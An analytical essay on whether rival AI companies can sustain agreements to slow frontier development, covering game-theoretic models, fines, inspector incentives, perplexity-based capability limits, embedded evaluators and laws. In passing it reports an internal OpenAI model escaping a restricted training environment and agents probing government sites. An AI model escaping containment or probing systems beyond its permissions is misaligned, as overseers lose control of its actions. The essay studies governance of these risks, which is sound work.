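Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He welcomed federal standards but said the company needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That sounds less conditional than Amodei's position, although a company can address safety without slowing down. Hassabis approved of the direction and said the details needed work. Musk's post, as Berkowitz quotes it, contained no conditions or commitments.

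Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes's 2026 commentary, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

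David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. But in a stag hunt, even a sincere company would slow down only if it trusted its rival enough, so we can't tell from a refusal whether a company is insincere or merely afraid of its competitors.

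### What has followed

OpenAI did pause training of its latest models alone, though for a different reason. The pause came two weeks after the endorsements and was its second in three months, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first pause followed the breach of Hugging Face, and by August OpenAI had also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the September pause to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September.

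OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it did not ask its rivals to stop. A company will evidently slow down alone when its own systems alarm it, at least for a while. We don't know what OpenAI lost by pausing, or whether it would pause for longer when its own models seemed under control.

In November the two companies turned to industry-wide rules. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). So eleven weeks after the endorsements, the companies still had no common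 limit. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and he proposed a law with speed limits.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out four ways to make developers pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share one auditor and all pause if it found dangerous abilities in any member's models, or be required by law to pause. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary. Its November proposal points towards an agreement among the companies, while Amodei now wants a law.

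### The threat of a future race

Each company needs a reason to keep an agreement to slow down. One reason could be that companies choose their speed repeatedly. If one company speeds up now, its rivals may do the same later, and the resulting loss can outweigh what it gained before they did.

Suppose the ten firms from the earlier example decide every year whether to make the safety effort. Each gets 2 a year if all ten make it, 2.7 in a year when it is the only one to skip, and 0 if nobody makes it. Every firm makes the effort until somebody skips it and then never makes it again, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. A firm that cheats therefore gets 2.7 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 every year.

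Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of payoff next year. Complying for ever is worth 2/(1 − *δ*), so it beats cheating if 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2.7, or *δ* ≥ 0.26. Even quite impatient firms would comply. But the cheat keeps getting 2.7 for as long as nobody notices, so slow detection means that firms have to care more about the future:

| Years of cheating before the others react | Lowest *δ* at which complying pays |
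|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.76 |

*δ* also depends on the chance that the game ends. If a firm discounts next year's profits by 10% and sees a 40% chance that somebody will win the AI race outright before then, its *δ* is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It would comply if the others could catch it cheating within two years, but not if they needed three. If firms knew which year would be the last, they would all cheat in that year because no punishment could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and so on back to the start.

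Punishing a firm that skips its share also hurts the other nine, which each lose 2 a year by giving up their own safety work. They would be better off forgiving the cheat, and a firm that expects forgiveness has no reason to comply. If they carry out the threat, the public loses the safety work of all ten.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written within two weeks of Amodei's essay, asks when profit-maximising firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment. The model works as follows:

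- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never loses what it has built.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents how much capability the world can handle, given the current state of safety research and institutions.
- Only the more capable firm determines the risk. While it is at or below the threshold there is none. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.
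- A firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*.

In the paper's main example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2. With these values, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability raises its own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Firms discount future profits at a rate of *r* = 3 per unit of time.

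Above the threshold, disasters strike at a rate called the hazard. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. If the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

### Low, intermediate and high risk

Two firms that are both at the safety threshold can pace, meaning they advance with it at speed *g* and run no risk. If both race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each gains from its own progress (*α*) and loses from its rival's (*β*). Both firms are better off pacing when the effective hazard exceeds this extra growth.

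If a firm's rival will race anyway, the rival's progress will hurt the firm whatever it does, so racing adds (1 − *g*)*α* to the firm's own growth. The firm races unless the hazard is higher than that. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to match its rival's choice to pace or race, as in a stag hunt.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing; firms cannot sustain pacing |
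| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing; racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium |

In the pacing equilibrium, if one firm pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and once they are level they can go back to pacing. The equilibrium therefore doesn't need a grim trigger, which avoids some of the problems with threats that nobody wants to carry out. Fudenberg and Koh also found that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger sustains pacing under the same condition, which is that pacing together is worth more than racing together.

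Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so the threat of a future race cannot deter them. With a constant hazard of 0.4 in the example, racing together is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing together 0.400, even though racing brings a 33% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also bore some of the public's losses. This is the region where the public most needs an outside enforcer.

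The most profitable agreement is also not always the safest. If firms are patient enough, they can take turns advancing beyond the safety threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing, but each turn carries a risk of disaster. The firms in the main example are too impatient to sustain this arrangement.

### A hazard of 0.9

Fudenberg and Koh's example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so it falls between the cutoffs. Pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together 0.345, measured in units of time at the firm's current rate of profit. The payoff formula also gives the value of being the only firm to race or to pace, if the hazard is constant and neither firm ever reacts to the other:

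| This firm | Its rival | Payoff to this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Paces | 0.417 |
| Paces | Paces | 0.400 |
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Paces | Races | 0.256 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing is possible because the rival can react. If it sees the other firm speed up and follows at once, the defector gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than the 0.400 it would have got by continuing to pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race can expect only 0.256 from pacing throughout, so both firms racing is also an equilibrium.

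The paper also considers a leader that slows down temporarily. The leader starts exactly on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and paces until the rival draws level, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader starts racing again and ends up with 0.340, slightly below the 0.345 it would get by racing from the outset. If the rival starts pacing instead, the leader gets 0.370 by the same formula.

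The leader therefore risks about 0.005 to gain 0.025. It should try slowing down if it sees more than a 17% chance that the rival will join in. With a lead of 0.2, the required chance rises to 48%. With a constant hazard, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better to keep racing, even if it is certain the rival would pace after catching up. Such a leader earns at least 2.4 times as much as its rival.

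The leader in this equilibrium gives up its lead, whereas Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Sacks and other critics have objected that a slowdown could freeze the leading companies' position (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). In the model, a firm that is behind has good reason to refuse a deal that froze positions. Only the leader's capability creates risk, so the follower can catch up and earn more without adding to it.

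A firm that stays ahead keeps its rivals racing. Amodei's second essay says Anthropic can do the most to move other companies towards better safety practices when it is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to compete on both safety and speed of development, and that even its own safety standards are too low to make this a good trade.

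### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's capability only after this lag, so it may discover a breach too late. By then, a rival that has been racing in secret is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead when the firm starts racing too.

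Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values above, their formula puts the value of secretly racing at

*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*)

| Lag *L* | Payoff from secretly racing | Payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Firms would keep pacing only if the lag were no longer than about 0.61 units of time, a limit calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula rather than reported in their paper. It doesn't translate into months. If the profits of two racing firms grew 2.7-fold a year, one unit would be a year and the limit about seven months, but those firms would also value a dollar of next year's profit at only five cents today.

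How the limit changes is more useful. At a hazard of 0.7 it drops to 0.20, so firms that see less danger need to observe each other's work sooner. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Impatience also shortens the limit, from 0.61 to 0.44 when *r* rises from 3 to 4. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares and that AI stocks fell after the September endorsements. Shareholders who want quick returns could make a slowdown harder to sustain even if every manager believed in it.

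Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would achieve much, arguing that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because governments can punish banks. In the model, he is right below the lower cutoff, where firms would race even if they could observe each other fully. Between the cutoffs, information can be enough without a government penalty, because the rival can punish a firm that races by racing too. This requires the evaluators' findings to reach the rival, so an evaluator who reported only to the company's own board would not shorten the lag.

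The formula probably understates the problem with hidden capabilities, because it assumes an AI model creates neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. But the model behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and the one that escaped in September was an internal research model. Amodei also says AI's growing ability to build its successors is driving much of the recent acceleration, so a company could use a hidden model to speed up its own research. That would make secret racing more profitable than the formula implies.

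### More than two firms, and safety that somebody has to pay for

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. In a larger industry, any firm that passes the others can raise the risk for all of them, including those that are pacing. Suppose several companies agree to move at half speed while an outsider, twelve months of full-speed work behind, keeps racing. The outsider catches up after 24 months. The agreement allows two years of slower progress, after which its members have to choose between racing again and falling behind. Amodei placed this limit on pacing. Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese companies were having similar second thoughts.

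Punishment is also harder to target in a larger group. If one of two firms breaks the agreement, the other can speed up in response and hurt only the violator. With four firms, speeding up also hurts the two that kept the agreement, and they may speed up in turn.

In the model, the safety threshold rises at rate *g* without anybody paying for it. If firms had to fund the safety research themselves, they could free-ride on each other even while both paced perfectly. Suppose a safety programme costing 0.02 would raise *g* from 0.4 to 0.5. In the example, the value of pacing would rise from 0.385 to 0.400 for each firm, a gain of about 0.015. The programme would be worth having for the two firms together, but neither would pay for it alone. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag would be 0.25 without the programme, compared with 0.61 with it, so free-riding on safety research can undermine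 an agreement on speed.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.50 to 0.56 pushes the upper cutoff below the hazard, so racing throughout stops being an equilibrium. This effect is less reliable if the danger grows gradually with the distance above the threshold, because racing can then remain an equilibrium at low enough risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

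Safety research may also depend on the capabilities it is supposed to keep up with. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, *g* is not constant, and firms that pause too early may wait a long time with little change in the threshold.

The two firms also have the same top speed, so a follower at top speed never falls further behind the leader. The race has no finish line either. The threat of a rival's later response is much weaker if AI that improves AI lets the leader pull away, or if one firm can win for good.

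Finally, both firms in this game know the hazard and can see where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about both. As in the one-shot game, a worried firm that expects a more optimistic rival to race will race too. OpenAI's proposed use of perplexity would not settle this disagreement, because perplexity measures how capable a model is. Two companies could accept the same score and still disagree about whether anyone knows how to control the model.

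## What makes keeping a commitment pay better than breaking it?

Rivals can't deter a firm that races in secret if they find out too late to respond. Someone else then has to penalize firms that break their word, for example with a fine, expulsion from an industry body or a ban on selling a model. The penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating, but inspectors make mistakes, and a firm that intends to comply won't sign if a single false finding could ruin it.

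### The range of workable fines

In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to join an agreement, membership was worth *V* = 0.48 and complying cost *C* = 0.20. Cheating brought a further gain of *G* = 0.35 and cost *H* = 0.10 to hide. Nobody punished cheats, so the firm did best by joining and cheating.

Now add a fine, *F*. Inspectors fine a cheating member with probability *d* and mistakenly fine a complying one with probability *m*. The expected payoffs become:

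- Stay outside: 0
- Join and comply: *V* − *C* − *mF*
- Join and cheat: *V* + *G* − *H* − *dF*

Complying beats cheating if (*d* − *m*)*F* is more than *G* + *C* − *H*. It beats staying outside if *mF* is less than *V* − *C*. A workable fine has to meet both conditions:

(*G* + *C* − *H*)/(*d* − *m*) < *F* < (*V* − *C*)/*m*

Suppose inspectors fine a cheating firm 50% of the time and an honest firm 6% of the time. The lowest fine that deters cheating is then 0.45/0.44, or 1.02, and the highest fine that an honest firm will accept is 0.28/0.06, or 4.67.

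| Fine | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.73 | Cheat |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | Cheat |
| 2 | 0.16 | −0.27 | Comply |
| 4 | 0.04 | −1.27 | Comply |
| 5 | −0.02 | −1.77 | Stay outside |

An expelled member loses the value of membership, which is 0.48. That is less than half the lowest workable fine, so expulsion alone would deter this firm only if inspectors were almost certain to catch it breaking the commitment.

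The fine needed to deter cheating rises with the gain from cheating. If secret training gave a firm a lead worth 2 instead of 0.35, only a fine above 4.77 would deter it. But honest firms would accept no more than 4.67, so no fine would work at these error rates. Agreements are easiest to enforce when cheating gains a firm little, and hardest when a firm thinks it is about to win the race.

### Better inspectors and bigger fines

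A bigger fine deters cheats, but it also costs honest firms more when inspectors fine them by mistake. Catching more cheats without making more mistakes also deters cheating, and it leaves a complying firm's payoff unchanged. If inspectors make fewer mistakes, honest firms lose less by joining and gain more by staying honest.

| Chance of fining a cheat | Chance of fining an honest firm | Lowest workable fine | Highest workable fine |
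|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 75% | 6% | 0.65 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 6% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.96 | 9.33 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| 25% | 12% | 3.46 | 2.33 (no fine works) |

A workable fine exists only if *m*/*d* is below (*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *G* − *H*), which is 38% here. If inspectors fine honest firms more than 38% as often as they fine cheating firms, no fine of any size will make the agreement work.

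Inspectors can easily catch more cheats by demanding less proof, but they will also make more false findings. Suppose a lower standard of proof raises the chance of catching a cheat (*d*) from 50% to 70% and the chance of a false finding (*m*) from 6% to 20%. The lowest workable fine falls only from 1.02 to 0.90, while the highest falls from 4.67 to 1.40. A government that wants tougher enforcement would do better to pay for more thorough inspections.

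Vague rules also lead to false findings of violation. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company and its critics interpreted the same sentence in its framework differently. If OpenAI's reading was sincere, an inspector who agreed with the critics would have fined a firm that thought it was complying. Clearer wording would make such mistakes rarer and false excuses harder to defend.

### Punishing only those who promised

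These fines apply only to members, but a government could instead punish every developer that skips precautions. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compared the two approaches in the short race described earlier, where unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Firms in that race face a dilemma only when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%.

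Before each race, two firms can now promise each other to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it. Each firm follows one of five strategies:

- Promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Promise and keep the promise, but never punish anyone.
- Promise and then work unsafely.
- Refuse to promise and work unsafely.
- Refuse to promise but work safely anyway.

Firms using either of the first two strategies work unsafely if the other firm refuses to promise.

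In Han and colleagues' model, punishment slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the honest firm that imposes it. If the honest firm drops from 1 to 0.7, it still moves faster than the cheat. If it drops to 0, the cheat pulls ahead, and they found that some cheats can then survive. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing without slowing the honest firm.

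The option to promise improved the outcome for two reasons, which average earnings per development step help explain. These averages use the paper's values and exclude the cost of making the promise.

| Pair of firms | 20% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both promise and work safely | 51 | 51 |
| At least one refuses, so both work unsafely | 62 | 31 |

When the risk is 60%, a firm that promises and punishes earns 51 when paired with another firm that does the same. If its rival refuses to promise, the firm also works unsafely, so the rival can't overtake it while it is being careful. Both then earn 31, the same as two firms that refuse. Promising therefore spreads. When the risk is 20%, refusing earns more, so most firms refuse and work fast.

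A rule that punishes all unsafe development would slow the firms at 20% risk as well, and they would lose the difference between 62 and 51. A regulator who knew the risk could leave them alone, but regulators seldom know it while a technology is new. With voluntary promises, the regulator doesn't have to know, because firms stay out when the promise would cost them more than it is worth. (The firms don't have to calculate the risk either, since they copy others that earn more.)

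The model assumes that a partner or institution identifies every broken promise and never accuses an honest firm, which is very optimistic. In the fine example, this would mean *d* = 1 and *m* = 0, so any fine above 0.45 would deter cheating and no fine would be too high for honest firms. With embedded staff and good records, inspectors might come close to this accuracy for a promise to run certain tests, but they are much less likely to for a promise to give safety enough weight in decisions.

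The promises are also between only two firms, while a real agreement might include a dozen. If one firm's refusal released all the others from their promises, a reckless firm could undo the whole agreement. The comparison between 62 and 51 counts only what the firms earn, so at a 20% risk of harming the public, a refusal to promise may be profitable for both firms and still be a bad outcome.

### Inspectors who may shirk

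Careful inspection is expensive, so an inspector may save money by looking less closely. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem in a regulatory market, a proposed system in which a government sets safety targets and licenses private inspection firms, and every AI company has to hire one.

An inspector in the model can be thorough or careless. Being thorough gives the inspector a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company but reduces the inspector's payoff by 1. A careless inspector avoids that loss but catches nobody. AI companies see which kind of inspector they have before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only under a thorough inspector. An unsafe company that is caught usually has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

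Bova and colleagues found that paying inspectors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't keep companies safe. Once companies see that an inspector is thorough, they behave safely, so the inspector catches nobody and can't recover its costs. It then becomes careless, and the companies become unsafe again.

They recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every inspector but takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. With a payment of 1.2, inspectors earn the following under each scheme:

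| AI companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough inspector | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the vigilant scheme, a thorough inspector keeps its payment because the companies it watches are safe, and a careless one loses it. The payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being thorough. A larger bounty wouldn't achieve this. Above 1.67, it would make thorough inspection profitable while companies were unsafe, but the profit would disappear as soon as the companies reacted.

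The vigilant scheme isn't perfectly stable. If companies develop safely whatever the inspector does, a careless inspector earns 1.20 and a thorough one only 0.20. Inspectors then start to become careless, and unsafe development can return. Some inspectors in the simulations stayed careless for this reason.

A government inspector with the same 60% detection rate deterred more unsafe development than the private market did, but it also slowed companies when the risk was low. Bova and colleagues prefer the private market on balance. They add that if AI failures do enough harm to people outside the industry, over-regulation matters less, and larger payments and stricter detection may be worth their cost.

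This incentive depends on the government finding out when an inspector has missed something, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only one miss in four, a careless inspector would usually keep its money, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make thorough inspection pay. With AI, a miss might be discovered only after an accident, possibly years later. Bova and colleagues therefore think governments need their own ability to monitor advanced AI, even if private firms do most of the inspecting.

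Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more for inspectors who they think will judge them kindly. A government could limit this by assigning inspectors, although companies would then have less freedom to choose the most competent one. Private inspectors could enforce both the government's targets and companies' voluntary promises, which would make the promises more credible. But Bova and colleagues don't think promises can replace the targets, because firms ignore harm to others when they decide whether to promise.

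### Limits on capability

Inspectors need a standard to check companies against, such as the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

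Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. In the fine example, this leaves *d*, *m* and *F* unspecified. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh for an opening proposal, but so far a company could endorse it without giving anything up.

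Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested, is at least precise, and better models score lower on it. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 25% would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

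Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the old rate, companies would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the current score. At the new rate, they would reach it in less than eight months, so they would have to agree on safeguards quickly.

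Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), admitted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In the models described earlier, publication shortens the time a firm can race unseen, which helps firms slow down together. But it also lets a firm see when a rival is close behind, which can make the firm cut its own safety work.

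Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called perplexity "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can game it, and that such a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

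### Meeting the limit without slowing down

Kaplan's objections are a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Perplexity can miss large differences in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same perplexity after the first stage of training, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

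Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the leading companies' models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Companies under a cap would also move researchers and computing power into the later stages of training, so progress might slow by less.

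A company can also meet a perplexity limit by worsening its model's score on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite and it meets any limit. An auditor would notice this at once. Subtler changes, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at a time, are harder to judge because the company might have an honest reason for them. An auditor who treated such a change as cheating could be wrong.

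Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers can keep finding better training methods while a limit is in force, even if they may not use them on a larger model. A company that later breaks the limit can use all of these methods at once, so the gain from cheating grows the longer everyone else complies. In the fine example, suppose *G* starts at 0.35 and rises by 0.1 a month. After about 16 months, no fine would both deter cheats and keep honest firms in. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods too, though inspectors would find such research much harder to observe than a score.

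Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance. It would delay some progress, and companies could improve the rule as they found its gaps. Their argument is persuasive as long as companies treat the limit as a first step. It would be less persuasive if governments took the limit as proof that the problem was solved and dropped stronger measures. They consider this possible but unlikely to outweigh the benefit.

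A numerical rule produces few false findings, so honest firms will accept a large fine for breaking it, but firms can meet the number while ignoring its purpose. A broad rule such as "keep risk acceptably low" leaves fewer loopholes, but inspectors will sometimes punish firms that honestly tried to comply. One way to combine the two would be to have auditors examine a firm's training data and methods when it crosses a numerical threshold, and to penalize the firm only on the basis of their findings. Firms that stayed just below the threshold would still escape, so auditors would also need to visit some firms at random.

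Using several measures would help too, because a company would have to game all of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to Kaplan's worry about AI improving itself without human oversight. But the figures come from inside the company, so outsiders can't check them without access.

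### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has started to provide such access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company said that METR's staff now had "employee-like access" and would publish the results of their risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

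Anthropic can still withhold a great deal of evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

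Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the evidence that would best convince a rival that Anthropic was keeping to a limit might also help the rival catch up. A trusted evaluator can avoid this problem by sharing its conclusion without the evidence. METR is well placed to do this because it also works with OpenAI. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

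However, rivals would have to trust the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that they should not. This was in September, a month before Anthropic announced that METR's staff had started. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

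Personal ties don't prove that METR's findings are biased, and its openness about the redactions counts in its favour. The company's power to end the arrangement is a more serious problem. An evaluator that depends on the company for access may lose that access by finding too much, whereas under vigilant incentives an inspector loses money by missing something. A company that dismissed METR would attract bad publicity, which gives METR some protection, but probably less in a dispute over technical details that few outsiders could follow.

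Publication is also the only penalty METR can impose. After a damaging report, Anthropic might lose the goodwill its promises earn, much as an expelled member loses the value of membership. In the fine example, losing membership was enough to deter a breach only if detection was almost certain. Embedded staff make detection more likely, so together with the threat of publication they might deter small breaches. Both would do much less to stop a company that believed a secret breach could win it the race.

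### A standards body and two laws

In mid-September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. An AI body would need similar powers to work the way FINRA does.

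Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to outsiders, and a duty to fix what testers find. She warned that without these, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

Laws can impose both a duty and a penalty for breaching it. California's SB 53, which Anthropic met with a separate, thinner framework, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. As enacted, it allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable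 general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but the Act still applies to companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The Act as adopted let the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

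| | Access | Right to publish | Independence | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Yes, but Anthropic can redact | Depends on Anthropic for access | None beyond publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Yes, with possible redactions and delays | Depend on OpenAI for access | None beyond publicity |
| Proposed standards body | Tests before release | Undecided in September | Leading developers were designing it | Undecided in September |
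| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports, no resident inspectors | Companies must publish their frameworks | State government | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can publish its decisions, but must protect trade secrets | European Commission | Up to 3% of revenue, or removal from the market |

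Governments that can punish companies see less of what happens inside them from day to day than the evaluators with the best access, who have the least power to punish.

The legal maximums also look small beside what a leading company might gain. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and with the same 50% and 6% chances as before, a $1 million fine lowers the expected value of cheating, compared with complying, by $440,000. It would deter only breaches worth less than that, which is about 12 minutes' revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million, which lowers the expected value of cheating by $264 million, or about five days' revenue. A company that could release a major model several weeks early by skipping tests might still profit from doing so. Removal from the European market would cost far more than either fine, so it is the more credible deterrent if the Commission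 is willing to use it.

SB 53 also leaves the content of a framework largely to the company, which can avoid fines by promising less. The European code specifies more of what a framework must contain, and signatories send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories can still choose many of their own thresholds, so officials have to judge both whether a threshold is reasonable and whether the company respected it.

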